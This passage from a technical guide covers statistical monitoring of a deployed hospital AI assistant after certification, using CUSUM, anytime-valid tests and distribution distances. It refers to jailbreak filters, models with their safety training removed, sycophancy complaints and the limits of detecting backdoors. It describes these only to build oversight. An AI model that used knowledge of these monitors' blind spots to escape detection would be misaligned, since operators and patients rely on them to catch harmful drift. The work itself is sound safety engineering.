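where the semicolon means "followed by" and $I$ means that nothing changes. Under the equation, building an argument from the indicators and then listing its indicators must return the original set. Under the inequality, the full argument may contain more reasoning than the bare one, but it must contain all the reasoning that the indicators need. In practice, each indicator needs a place in the argument, and each measurable part of the argument needs an indicator. The hospital's Monday dashboard fails on both counts, because it has a number for answer length that supports no finding and no number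 for dose errors.

### A procedure for making the links

Many operators choose signals because their software already produces them. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, start from the safety case instead and ask what could defeat each part of it. Combined with Leveson's rules for keeping records, their method gives the hospital five steps:

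1. Restate the finding as a claim about the present, with its conditions.
2. Ask what would make the claim false.
3. Choose a signal that would move in that event.
4. Record the baseline from the validation data.
5. Name the action and the person responsible.

The best time to link each signal to a validation finding is at certification, while the testers still remember why they believed each result. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing robots and similar systems, recommends that the safety evidence state which changes or observations require new tests or restrictions on use.

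For example, in Finding C the assistant passed all 300 emergency messages to a nurse, but this does not prove that it passes on every emergency. An assistant that missed 1% of emergencies would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. It is therefore reasonable to claim that the assistant now passes on at least 99% of emergencies when an adult describes the emergency in English, in a single message, to the validated configuration. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes similar conditions in its argument for an AI assistant, such as the requirement that the safeguards in the test be no stronger than those in use.

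Several events could make the claim about emergencies false. An update could make the model worse at recognising a heart attack, the IT department could rename the alert function, or patients could start to mention their symptoms only after ten messages about something else. Leveson advises against dropping causes that seem unlikely, because people estimate such probabilities badly and investigators often find that somebody had identified the cause of an accident and dismissed it as too unlikely. It is better to ask whether the event could plausibly happen while the system is in service.

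Each cause needs a signal that would respond to it. Rerunning the 300 messages with the live version of the alert function would expose both a renamed function and a model that had stopped recognising heart attacks. It would not reveal that patients were mentioning their symptoms later, but the hospital could find that by reading a sample of long conversations. Signals can also come from written records. In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example of a driverless car, the monitors include maintenance records, with a trigger if nobody has calibrated the camera for six months.

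The baseline for the rerun is 300 out of 300. The hand-off rate has no baseline in the validation data, because the testers sent only emergencies and real patients mostly ask about other things. The hospital has to measure that rate in the first weeks of service and rerun the 300 messages at the same time. Without the rerun, a fault that was already present would become part of the hand-off baseline.

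A margin that suits one finding may not suit another. For Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's car, a review starts when the car misses pedestrians 10% more often than it did in its tests. The car comfortably exceeded the safety requirement in those tests, so the review starts while the car still meets the requirement. A 10% margin would be useless for finding C, because 10% of zero missed emergencies is zero.

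Finally, before any signal changes, the hospital should write down how it will respond if one does. Leveson warns that people tend to explain away bad news that conflicts with other goals, and suggests that somebody outside the project may need to do the monitoring. The head of nursing would be a better choice to monitor finding C than the IT manager, who wants to keep costs down.

| Finding | What could make it false | Direct signal (March baseline) | Indirect signals | First action and person responsible |
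|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses harmful requests | An update or prompt change that weakens refusals | Rerun of the 400 requests (388 refused) | Refusals by type of message; identity alarm | Compare the answers in pairs and check recent changes: patient-safety officer |
| B: few dose errors | A new model, an edited drug reference or a new maximum dose | Rerun of the 1,000 questions, scored by current medical rules (8 errors) | Pharmacists' corrections; changed hash of the drug reference | Have a pharmacist check answers about the affected drugs: chief pharmacist |
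| C: passes emergencies to a nurse | A broken alert function, or a model that misses symptoms | Rerun of the 300 messages (300 passed on) | Hand-off rate; failed tool calls | Send all messages about symptoms to a nurse: head of nursing |
| D: filter stops jailbreaks | A looser filter or a new attack | The 200 old prompts (190 stopped) and a set of new ones (no baseline) | Filter triggers per 1,000 messages; changed filter settings | Compare the filter with the approved settings: security manager |
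| E: covers adults writing in English | New groups of patients | Share of messages from under-18s or in other languages (none in the tests) | Questions about school; a new clinic joining the service | Send these patients to staff until tests cover them: service manager |

Scope limit E, an assumption about who uses the assistant, needs signals as much as the findings do. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes the same arrangement in SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case is combined with a monitor that detects inputs unlike those the system was developed for.

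There is some evidence that a structured search finds signals people would otherwise miss. Leveson describes an experiment at a drinking-water plant in which a related method, EWaSAP, produced 43 warning signs. The staff had been using only 6 of them, and the plant added 14 signs to its safety system. The experiment did not measure whether the new signs prevented accidents. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrate their own method on a simplified example and leave independent case studies to later work.

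The table could also become a formality. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises advanced AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy and giving limited attention to evidence from the rest of a system's life. It warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what its writers already believed. The hospital's table would have this fault if the head of nursing had never seen it, or if nobody had a budget to rerun the 300 messages.

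### How much a signal can prove

Under Koopman and Kane's definition, a claim is false as soon as its indicator crosses the threshold. This definition suits a repeated test, which measures the finding directly. If the assistant forwards only 270 of the 300 emergency messages (90%), the claim that it forwards at least 99% is false for messages like these, whatever the cause.

A traffic signal is usually a proxy, because it can also change for reasons unrelated to the finding. Proxies are most useful when they are close to the outcome that matters. ACR Assess-AI, a programme for monitoring medical imaging AI in several healthcare facilities, derives a likely diagnosis from each radiologist's report and compares it with the AI model's prediction. Experts then review the results, because the report can be wrong too. The hospital could compare the assistant's decisions with nurses' notes in the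 same way.

An identity alarm calls every validation finding into question without showing that any of them is wrong. In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example, an unapproved software version leads to an investigation of what changed and which claims the change affects. The operator can respond to the alarm with a documented rebuttal, such as evidence that the system is still well within its safety limits.

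#### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far a proxy should lower confidence in a finding. Suppose the hospital is 90% confident that finding C still holds when the monthly hand-off rate falls below its limit. Past records suggest that this happens in 10% of months even when C holds. Trials with deliberately damaged copies of the assistant suggest that it happens in 60% of months when C is false. The hospital's new confidence is

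$$P(C \text{ holds} \mid \text{drop}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = 60\%$$

The drop is a good reason to investigate, but C is still more likely true than false. A month without a drop would have raised confidence in C only from 90% to 95%, because 40% of faults cause no drop.

The size of the effect depends on the ratio of the 60% to the 10%. If the hand-off rate fell below the limit equally often with and without a fault, the hospital's confidence would stay at 90%.

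The hospital then reruns the 300 messages, and the assistant forwards all of them. Suppose this test would miss 10% of the faults that could make C false, such as those that appear only in long conversations. Confidence in C then rises from 60% to 94%, which is higher than it was before the proxy lowered it.

A second proxy can mislead if it repeats the information in the first. The hospital might also count the alerts on the nurses' screens and find that they have fallen too. If it treated this as independent evidence of the same strength, its confidence would fall to 20%. But both counts record the same hand-offs, so its confidence should stay at 60%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the pieces share a cause.

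#### Penalising violations at once

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, deliberately depart from this kind of calculation. Their method divides opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With $r$ successes and $s$ violations, these are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

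Ten observations, two of which are violations, give a belief of 0.67 and a disbelief and uncertainty of 0.17 each. More observations reduce the uncertainty, whether they support the claim or not.

A large body of test data can hide a recent failure. In the paper's example, a system that detects traffic cones at roadworks found 2,334 cones in its tests and missed 106. Adding ten new cones, four of them missed, would lower its measured success rate only from 95.7% to 95.5%. The paper's method therefore moves some belief directly to disbelief as soon as violations occur, and restores belief slowly during periods without violations.

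This suits a system where a late response is worse than a false alarm. But the result is no longer an ordinary probability, so the hospital could not use it in place of the 60% above. Herd and Heinemann have tried the method only in a simulation, where they knew the correct position of every cone. Their suggestion to increase uncertainty when no new evidence arrives would be useful with any method.

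### Gaps in the links

A finding with no signal is the most obvious gap. If the hospital never rescored dose answers, B could become false while every chart stayed normal. A signal can also cover only some of the ways a finding could fail. Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even though its indicator is still within the limit. For example, the hand-off rate could stay level if the assistant missed more heart attacks but sent more patients with colds to the nurse.

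Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves with "meta-SPIs". One detects harm that occurs when no lower-level indicator has moved. Another detects violations that arrive faster than staff can analyse them, and a third detects violations that continue after a supposed repair. The hospital could apply the first to every incident by asking which finding had failed and which signal should have warned of it. However, somebody may have to be harmed before this check works. Near misses, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches, can reveal the same gap earlier.

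The hospital may not be able to afford a signal for every finding. Even 300 correct results in a row cannot rule out a miss rate of one emergency in 200, and a much larger test might cost more than the hospital can spend. In that case, the hospital should record the finding as unmonitored and set a date for a new assessment. Leaving the finding out of the table would make the coverage look complete.

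A signal linked to no finding causes a different problem, because staff spend time on alarms that support no decision. Sometimes the hospital should remove the signal from the safety dashboard. Response time, for example, might belong on the IT department's chart. But such a signal can also reveal an omission in the certificate. If the hospital receives complaints about sycophancy, it should test for that behavior and add a finding.

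One signal can also bear on several findings. A change in the filter's settings bears on D and possibly on A, and an identity alarm bears on all four. Each finding needs its own verdict, but their chances of failure are not independent. If the hospital is 90% confident in each of the four after an alarm, multiplying the figures would give a 66% chance that all four hold. The true chance could be as high as 90% if a single fault would break them all, or as low as 60% if no two would fail in the same circumstances.

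Herd and Heinemann raise a related problem with using leading and lagging indicators for the same claim. A fall in hand-offs may appear within a week and the resulting hospital admissions a month later, so counting both in full would penalise the assistant twice for one fault. They recommend giving each indicator its own claim under a shared one, but leave how to handle overlapping evidence to future work.

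### Totals that hide a fall

A director can read a single safety score at a glance, but it can hide the failure that matters, as these invented October results show.

| Result | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmful requests refused | 388 of 400 | 392 of 400 |
| B: answers without a dose error | 992 of 1,000 | 995 of 1,000 |
| C: emergencies passed to a nurse | 300 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| D: jailbreaks stopped | 190 of 200 | 195 of 200 |
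| Total | 1,870 of 1,900 (98.4%) | 1,867 of 1,900 (98.3%) |

The total score has barely changed, but the assistant now misses one emergency in twenty. Small improvements in the other three findings have cancelled out most of the loss. Giving emergencies more weight in the score would help here, but a large enough improvement elsewhere could still hide a drop in emergency detection.

The same thing can happen within one finding. If 20 of finding A's 400 requests concern self-harm and the assistant stops refusing half of them, the overall refusal rate falls by 2.5 percentage points, less than the 3.4 points the test can reliably detect. Reporting self-harm separately would make the fall obvious. However, dividing the results further leaves fewer requests in each category, and having more categories makes a false alarm more likely.

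In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) build this separation into "production contracts". These are rules with measurable thresholds that the customer writes for its own product, not legal agreements with the supplier. The customer groups its tests by type of risk and sets a threshold for each group. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with its threshold, and any violation triggers a review before the customer adopts the update.

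Their example is an assistant that writes software. Its database code must pass more than 95% of the tests, all its structured data must be correctly formatted, and none of its code may contain a security violation. Good database code cannot compensate for a security violation. A hospital contract would have a separate line for each of findings A to D, and a rise in refusals could not make up for missed emergencies.

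A gate works best when the customer can choose whether to adopt an update. If the supplier changes the model without notice, patients are already using the new version when the tests run. The contract can then trigger a review or a switch to another system, but it cannot block the update.

Chishti and colleagues tested this approach in a very small trial. They wrote 25 prompts in three categories (login functions, data checks and structured output) and entered them by hand into the web interface for seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Structured output varied more between models than database and login code did, which an overall score could have hidden. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test of safe encoding on the next. The researchers suggest that an unannounced infrastructure change may have caused this, but chance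 is also a plausible explanation, because the output from some identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another.

Chishti and colleagues call the trial exploratory and say they chose their thresholds by intuition. Most comparisons were between models with different names, so the trial provides little evidence of how well a contract would detect a silent update. With an average of about eight prompts per category, a single failed prompt would lower a perfect score to about 88%, so the trial could hardly have tested a 95% threshold.

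## Deciding when a signal is an alarm

Every signal in the hospital's table moves a little from week to week, so each needs a limit beyond which somebody investigates. If the limit is too tight, staff investigate changes that never happened, and if it is too loose, they miss real changes or catch them only after more patients have received bad answers. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* describes the same trade-off in mobile networks. A phone has to detect quickly that it has moved into a new cell, but if it reacts too quickly, it switches back and forth between two cells.

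Moving the limit reduces one problem but makes another worse, while collecting more data can reduce all of them. It therefore helps to know how much data is needed to support a finding before choosing a limit.

### How many answers finding A needs

Suppose the hospital wants to notice if refusals of harmful requests fall from 97% to 94%, which would double the share of requests that succeed. For an ordinary 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of independent answers needed on each side is

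$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.97\times 0.03 + 0.94\times 0.06)}{0.03^2} \approx 750$$

Finding A has only 400 answers on each side, so the test would catch the fall about 54% of the time. The earlier figure of 3.4 points for 400 requests used the noise of an unchanged system, but answers vary more at 94% than at 97%. If the hospital cannot get more answers from the March system, it needs about 1,340 from the current one to make up for the small baseline.

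Pairing the answers by request, as in the October comparison, can reduce the number needed. Sending each of the 400 requests twice would help less than sending 800 different requests, because two answers to the same request are not independent.

### Why an ordinary test cannot run every day

A test at the 5% significance level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If the hospital runs it every day on fresh answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90. Over a year, the hospital should expect about 18 false alarms.

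The same problem occurs when a test is repeated on mostly old data after each new observation. Li tried this with a common monitoring method, a 5% test on a rolling window of recent scores. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries. When the judge did change, some of the alarms that seemed to detect the change came before it happened.

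If the hospital cut the false-alarm rate of each daily test to about 0.014%, the chance of a false alarm in a year would be 5%. But each test would ignore the days before it, so ten slightly bad days in a row would not add up to an alarm. Sequential methods combine the evidence across days and set their limits to account for repeated checking. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that deployed models need this kind of statistics because they are in continuous use and can behave differently after an update.

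### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a running score that rises with each failure and falls with each success. Factories have used it since the 1950s, and hospitals now use it to follow surgical complications. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the rule as

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + W_t)$$

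where $C_t$ is the score after answer $t$ and $W_t$ is the weight of that answer. The weight measures how much better the answer fits the bad failure rate than the normal one. For finding A, the normal rate is 3% and the bad rate is 6%, so

$$W_t = \ln\frac{0.06}{0.03} = 0.693 \text{ for a failure}, \qquad W_t = \ln\frac{0.94}{0.97} = -0.031 \text{ for a refusal}$$

About 22 refusals cancel one failure. The score therefore tends to rise if more than roughly one answer in 23 is a failure, and to fall otherwise. Here is a run of 54 answers:

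| Answers | Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 refusals | Score is already at zero | 0 |
| 1 failure | +0.693 | 0.69 |
| 10 refusals | −0.314 | 0.38 |
| 1 failure | +0.693 | 1.07 |
| 30 refusals | −0.942 | 0.13 |
| 1 failure | +0.693 | 0.82 |
| 5 refusals | −0.157 | 0.67 |
| 1 failure | +0.693 | 1.36 |

Without the floor at zero, months of good answers could offset a later bad run and hide it. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) points out this weakness in a simpler chart that surgeons use.

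The hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit. The next table gives approximate averages for several limits, assuming that the answers are independent and the hospital spreads 400 requests evenly over each month.

| Limit | Interval between false alarms at 97% | Delay in detecting a fall to 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,200 answers (5 months) | 190 answers (2 weeks) |
| 4 | 6,600 answers (16 months) | 270 answers (3 weeks) |
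| 5 | 18,700 answers (nearly 4 years) | 350 answers (just under 4 weeks) |
| 6 | 51,800 answers (nearly 11 years) | 430 answers (nearly 5 weeks) |

Raising the limit by one point roughly triples the time between false alarms and adds only about 80 answers to the delay. A limit of 5 looks reasonable for finding A, and the score of 1.36 in the example is far below it.

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains why the method is so widely used. When the rates before and after the change are known, no other rule with the same average interval between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. The paper also guarantees that a limit of $\ln \gamma$ gives an average of at least $\gamma$ answers between false alarms. This guarantee is very cautious here. A hospital that used it to get an interval of 18,700 answers would set the limit at 9.8 and wait about 750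 answers for an alarm instead of 350.

The average time between false alarms can mislead. Even when it is nearly four years, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is more than one in five. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues, 2023) describes the alternative, fixing the chance of a false alarm over a stated period. Hubig and colleagues do this by simulation. A program generates many sequences of answers at the normal failure rate and records the highest score in each. If the hospital will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, each sequence covers one year, and the alarm threshold is the score that only 5% of the sequences exceed.

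All these figures depend on the normal rate, which is uncertain because it is based on only 12 failures in 400. The true rate in March could easily have been 4%, in which case the limit of 5 would produce a false alarm about every 2,000 answers, or every five months. CUSUM also seems to need far less data than the 750 answers above partly because it treats the March rate as exact, while the fixed test allows for noise in the March result.

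After an alarm and a repair, the hospital normally resets the score to zero. *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* recommends restarting at half the limit, so that a failed repair shows up sooner. For finding A, starting at 2.5 would cut the average delay from about 350 answers to 220, while the average time to a false alarm would fall only from 18,700 to 17,800 answers. The chemical company DuPont used such head starts in more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day.

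### What an anytime-valid test guarantees

A CUSUM that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm. If nothing has changed, an anytime-valid test has at most a chosen chance, such as 5%, of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long it runs or how often somebody checks it. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor as one with this guarantee.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, explain the idea as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The hospital starts with an imaginary pot of £1. After each failure it multiplies the pot by 2 (0.06/0.03), and after each refusal by 0.969 (0.94/0.97). If the failure rate is still 3%, the average multiplier is

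$$0.03 \times 2 + 0.97 \times 0.969 = 1$$

so the bet is fair and the pot does not grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the pot will ever reach £20 to one in twenty. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) sets its alarm in this way, at 1 divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

The multipliers are the CUSUM weights in another form, since $e^{0.693} = 2$. Unlike the CUSUM score, the pot has no floor. If the failure rate doubled on the first day, the pot would reach £20 after about 270 answers on average. If the rate doubled after an uneventful year, the pot would have shrunk so much that it would take about 4,100 answers, or ten months, to reach £20. One solution is to start a new pot every month and raise the alarm level to £240. Each pot then has at most a 1 in 240 chance of ever causing a false alarm, so twelve pots have a combined chance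 of at most 5%. A fresh pot would take about 470 answers on average to detect the fall to 94%.

Betting on the wrong alternative can also leave a monitor unable to detect a real change, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns. The hospital's bet, designed for a failure rate of 6%, would still tend to lose money if the rate rose from 3% to 4%. Richter and colleagues train a small neural network on earlier batches of answers to choose the bet, instead of choosing it by hand.

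They tried their test on three open models after removing the models' safety training, comparing how toxic the old and new answers were. With up to 2,000 answers per test, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and its false-alarm rate on unchanged models stayed below 5%. Li's anytime-valid method raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged chatbot streams and detected a subtle update to the judge in 97% of runs. A classical detector that Li had carefully tuned to avoid false alarms detected the same update in 8% of runs.

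### Counting misses that almost never happen

Finding C needs a different approach, because its perfect result gives the hospital no baseline failure rate. The 300 messages only rule out miss rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. For a test of $n$ messages with no misses, this bound is roughly $3/n$. Showing that the assistant misses fewer than one emergency in a thousand would take about 3,000 messages with no misses.

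Suppose the true miss rate in March was 1% and an update doubles it to 2%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital would have to follow up about 900 real emergencies and raise the alarm at the fifteenth miss. If 20 patients a week write about an emergency, this would take 45 weeks. Detecting a rise to 5% would require only about 110 emergencies, with an alarm at the fourth miss, but by then four patients would have gone without a nurse.

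If the hospital treated a single miss as an alarm, an unchanged assistant would trigger one every five weeks at a true miss rate of 1%, and about one a year at 0.1%. The hospital cannot tell from the March test which of these to expect. A missed heart attack deserves an investigation in any case, but the hospital should not conclude from one miss that the assistant has become worse.

Hubig and colleagues found the same difficulty when they simulated quality monitoring in German hospitals. Small hospitals, with about seven relevant patients a year, usually got no alarm within the year even when their failure rate had risen. For a complication that affected about 1% of patients, a single case crossed the tightest workable limit, so about 15% of small hospitals with normal care would have received a false alarm. Real emergencies are therefore a poor main signal for finding C. The hospital can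 write thousands of test messages, but these show only how the assistant handles emergencies the testers imagined.

### Distances between whole sets of answers

A failure rate reduces each answer to pass or fail. A distance can compare the full range of outcomes. Total variation, the measure applied earlier to patients' messages, works for answers too. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* pairs it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of shares with their midpoint:

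$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Terms with a share of zero count as zero. Both measures run from 0, for identical sets, to 1, for sets with no outcome in common, but they respond differently to the same amount of change:

| Outcome | March | October, if refusals double | October, if a new fault appears |
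|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Refuses | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Passes the patient to a nurse | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Sends a blank reply | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Total variation from March | | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon from March | | 0.007 | 0.026 |

In both cases 5% of the outcomes have moved to a different category, so total variation is the same. The Jensen–Shannon figure is nearly four times as high for the blank replies because that outcome never occurred in March. Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore better for detecting new kinds of behaviour, though total variation is easier to explain to a hospital board.

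Neither distance shows what happened to individual requests. If ten requests switched from refusal to compliance and ten others switched the opposite way, both distances would be zero. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes from one version to the next. With 20 switches among 400 requests, that share is 5%. They stress that a share above zero is not a failure, since an update can improve outcomes, and they use the measure to find requests that somebody should read. An unchanged assistant also switches some outcomes by chance, so the hospital needs a null test to know what share is normal.

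### Certain but harmless, dangerous but invisible

Statistical certainty depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the change, so a change can be almost certain and still be unimportant. If a supplier compared a million messages from before an update with a million from after it, a rise in refusals from 2.0% to 2.2% would be about ten standard errors, yet the extra refusals might all be to requests for limericks. A large change can also be trivial, and a handful of answers can be enough to prove that the assistant now begins with "Hello" instead of "Hi".

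Suppose an update makes the assistant tell patients to take methotrexate every day. Patients with arthritis take it once a week, and a daily dose can kill. If two of finding B's 1,000 questions are about methotrexate, the error count rises from 8 to 10, a rise too small for any reasonable limit to catch. The distances would not change either, because the assistant answers the question before and after the update and only the content is different. Abbas and colleagues therefore advise pairing their measure with a check of whether the answers are correct.

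Richter and colleagues add a tolerance, a distance the model may move without triggering the test, to avoid alarms about harmless changes. An operator can choose it by measuring how far the model moves after a change they already accept, such as new sampling settings. But a tolerance for small changes also lets small dangerous ones through, and the researchers say their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors. Intuition about which changes are large can also be wrong. In their experiment, a model fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, including describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, moved further in toxicity than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

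This is a reason for the hospital to set limits by what a failure would do to a patient. It can ignore a large change in greetings. For methotrexate and a few other drugs where one mistake can kill, it should write dozens of questions about each and have a pharmacist read every wrong answer.

### Many signals and related probes

If the hospital watches 20 independent signals and tests each at 5%, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable 5% chance of a false alarm among the signals, so each is tested at 0.25%. Li's monitor does this for 30 combinations of topic and quality score. With a total false-alarm allowance of 10%, each pot has to reach 300 instead of 10 before it triggers an alarm.

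With 20 signals, the correction raises the alarm level for a finding A pot from £20 to £400, but this adds only about 250 answers to the average delay. The hospital can also divide the allowance unequally, for example by giving half of it to finding C and very little to the average length of an answer.

Merging the signals would avoid the correction but could hide a local fault. When Li made the answers worse in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the milder version of the fault, regardless of how many answers the expensive judge scored within the tested range. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it.

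Related probes also cause false alarms. Suppose the 400 requests consist of 100 questions in four wordings each. If the assistant starts to fail one question, it may fail all four versions, which adds 2.8 to the CUSUM score. Two such questions in quick succession would push the score past the limit of 5, although the hospital has learned of only two new failures. It should score each question once, or set the limit by simulating whole groups of wordings.

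The order of the probes matters too. If the 12 requests that the assistant failed in March all concern the same topic and are next to each other in the list, they will add 8.3 to the score and trigger an alarm in every run. Shuffling the list before each run prevents this.

Answers in real conversations are also related to each other. Xie points out that a user's next message depends on the last answer, and that feedback and changing sources of information link one interaction to the next. A limit calculated for independent answers can then produce far more false alarms than expected, for example when one frustrated patient sends the same message ten times. It is better to base the limit on past weeks of real traffic, with each patient's messages kept together, than on simulated coin tosses.

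### Baselines that creep

A real change in a system can invalidate its old baseline. Xie argues that when a monitor detects a break in a system's behaviour, the operator may have to suspend old calibration guarantees and rebuild them for the new system. Suppose the hospital had chosen a cut-off for the assistant's urgency score so that at most 1% of emergencies fell below it. If an update changes how the assistant assigns those scores, more than 1% of emergencies may fall below the same cut-off. The CUSUM weights for finding A would also need rechecking, because they assume a normal failure rate of 3%, which may no longer hold.

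Rebuilding the baseline is necessary, but it can hide practical drift. If the failure rate rose by half a percentage point every month and the hospital treated each month's rate as the new normal, the rate could rise from 3% to 9% in a year without triggering an alarm. A CUSUM that kept 3% as its normal rate would probably cross the limit of 5 within about five months.

The share of changed outcomes can mislead in a similar way when it is measured only between consecutive versions. Twelve updates that each change 2% of outcomes could leave the assistant different from the March version on as many as 24% of requests, or on none if the later updates reversed the earlier ones. The monthly figures would be the same either way.

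The hospital therefore needs two comparisons. Comparing the current version with the previous one helps to find which update caused a change. Comparing it with the March baseline shows whether the certificate's claim still holds. The hospital should keep that baseline until someone with the authority to approve a new one does so.

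## What an alarm does to the certificate

After an alarm, the hospital has to decide which uses of the assistant to allow patients that day, and whoever issued the certificate has to decide which of its findings people can still rely on. The hospital often cannot wait for the issuer's decision.

### Six responses

The table lists the possible responses, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | When it fits | Effect on the certificate |
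|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A signal has crossed its limit and nobody knows why | None yet, but the issuer notes which findings are in doubt |
| Rerun the affected tests | A known change could have altered some findings | Each retested finding gets a new figure and date |
| Narrow the approved use | The assistant fails for one group of patients or type of message | The scope shrinks to what the tests still support |
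| Restore the earlier configuration | An update caused the fault and the old version still exists | The old findings apply again if checks confirm the match |
| Suspend | A failure could seriously harm patients and no narrower limit would prevent it | Nobody may rely on it for now |
| Certify afresh | The old findings no longer describe the system or its purpose | A new certificate replaces it |

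The hospital does not have to take the responses in this order. If a rerun shows that the assistant now misses 15 of the 300 emergencies, the head of nursing should send every message about symptoms to a nurse that day and look for the cause afterwards.

Suspending the service can also harm patients, who would wait longer for advice unless enough nurses were available to answer their messages. If a nurse needs five minutes to answer a message, 2,000 messages a week take 167 hours, the work of more than four full-time nurses. A hospital that has arranged no cover in advance will be reluctant to suspend the assistant even when it should.

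Restoring the old configuration works only if a provider still offers it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. A customer's ability to go back could therefore depend on its host. The hospital should check the restored system against its sample from March. Going back can also undo repairs. For example, the March filter would let through every jailbreak the hospital has since learned to block.

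### When a partial retest is enough

Rerunning only some of the tests is accepted practice in product safety. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that under the Blue Guide, the EU's official guide to its product rules, a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a substantial change does not affect.

It is hard to show which aspects those are. For each finding it leaves untested, the hospital needs evidence from its configuration manifest, the supplier's records and identity tests that nothing else has changed. It also needs a reason, based on how the assistant works, why the known change could not affect the finding.

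| What changed | Tests to rerun | What would justify leaving the others |
|---|---|---|
| One page of the drug reference | B's questions about that drug | The assistant fetches the page only for questions about that drug |
| The alert function | C | The model receives exactly the same text as before, including the function's name and description |
| The input filter | A, C and D | The new filter lets through all of B's questions |
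| The weights or the reasoning level | A, B and C | The filter behind D is a separate program that runs before the model |

A change to the filter can affect finding C because a blocked message never reaches the model. If the filter starts blocking messages that mention an overdose, it will block some messages about emergencies. Finding B takes less work to check. The hospital can run the 1,000 medication questions through the filter alone, and if the filter lets them all through, no pharmacist has to read the answers again.

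A small sample cannot replace this reasoning. Sixty emergency messages without a miss would rule out only miss rates above about 5%, but finding C supports a claim of 1%. The sample is still worth running because it could expose a serious mistake in the hospital's account of how the parts fit together.

A change to one system can also affect others. CERRE describes an imaginary hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The supplier of the risk estimator releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward alarm may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it, because its testers validated it on the old scores. A partial retest therefore has to include every system that uses the changed output.

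If an identity test raises an alarm and the supplier does not explain it, the hospital has no basis for a partial retest and should rerun all the tests.

### Four sets of rules

Regulators and standards bodies also have to decide when an old approval is no longer enough. They approve different things, so an event that reopens one approval may not affect another.

| Rules | What they approve | What somebody must monitor | What reopens approval | Status in December 2026 |
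|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One system for a stated purpose | The system's performance throughout its life | A substantial modification | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Nothing, since developers assess their own models | Large-scale risks from the most advanced models | Good reason to doubt the developer's case for accepting the risks | In use, voluntary |
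| FDA change control plans | A medical device and a list of future changes to it | Whether each planned change meets criteria set in advance | A significant change outside the plan | In use, optional |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's way of managing AI | Whether the organisation's controls work | Serious failures at an audit, or expiry after three years | In use, voluntary |

#### The EU AI Act

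Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, or have an outside body do so, and declare that the system complies (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). The provider is generally the organisation that develops the system or has it developed.

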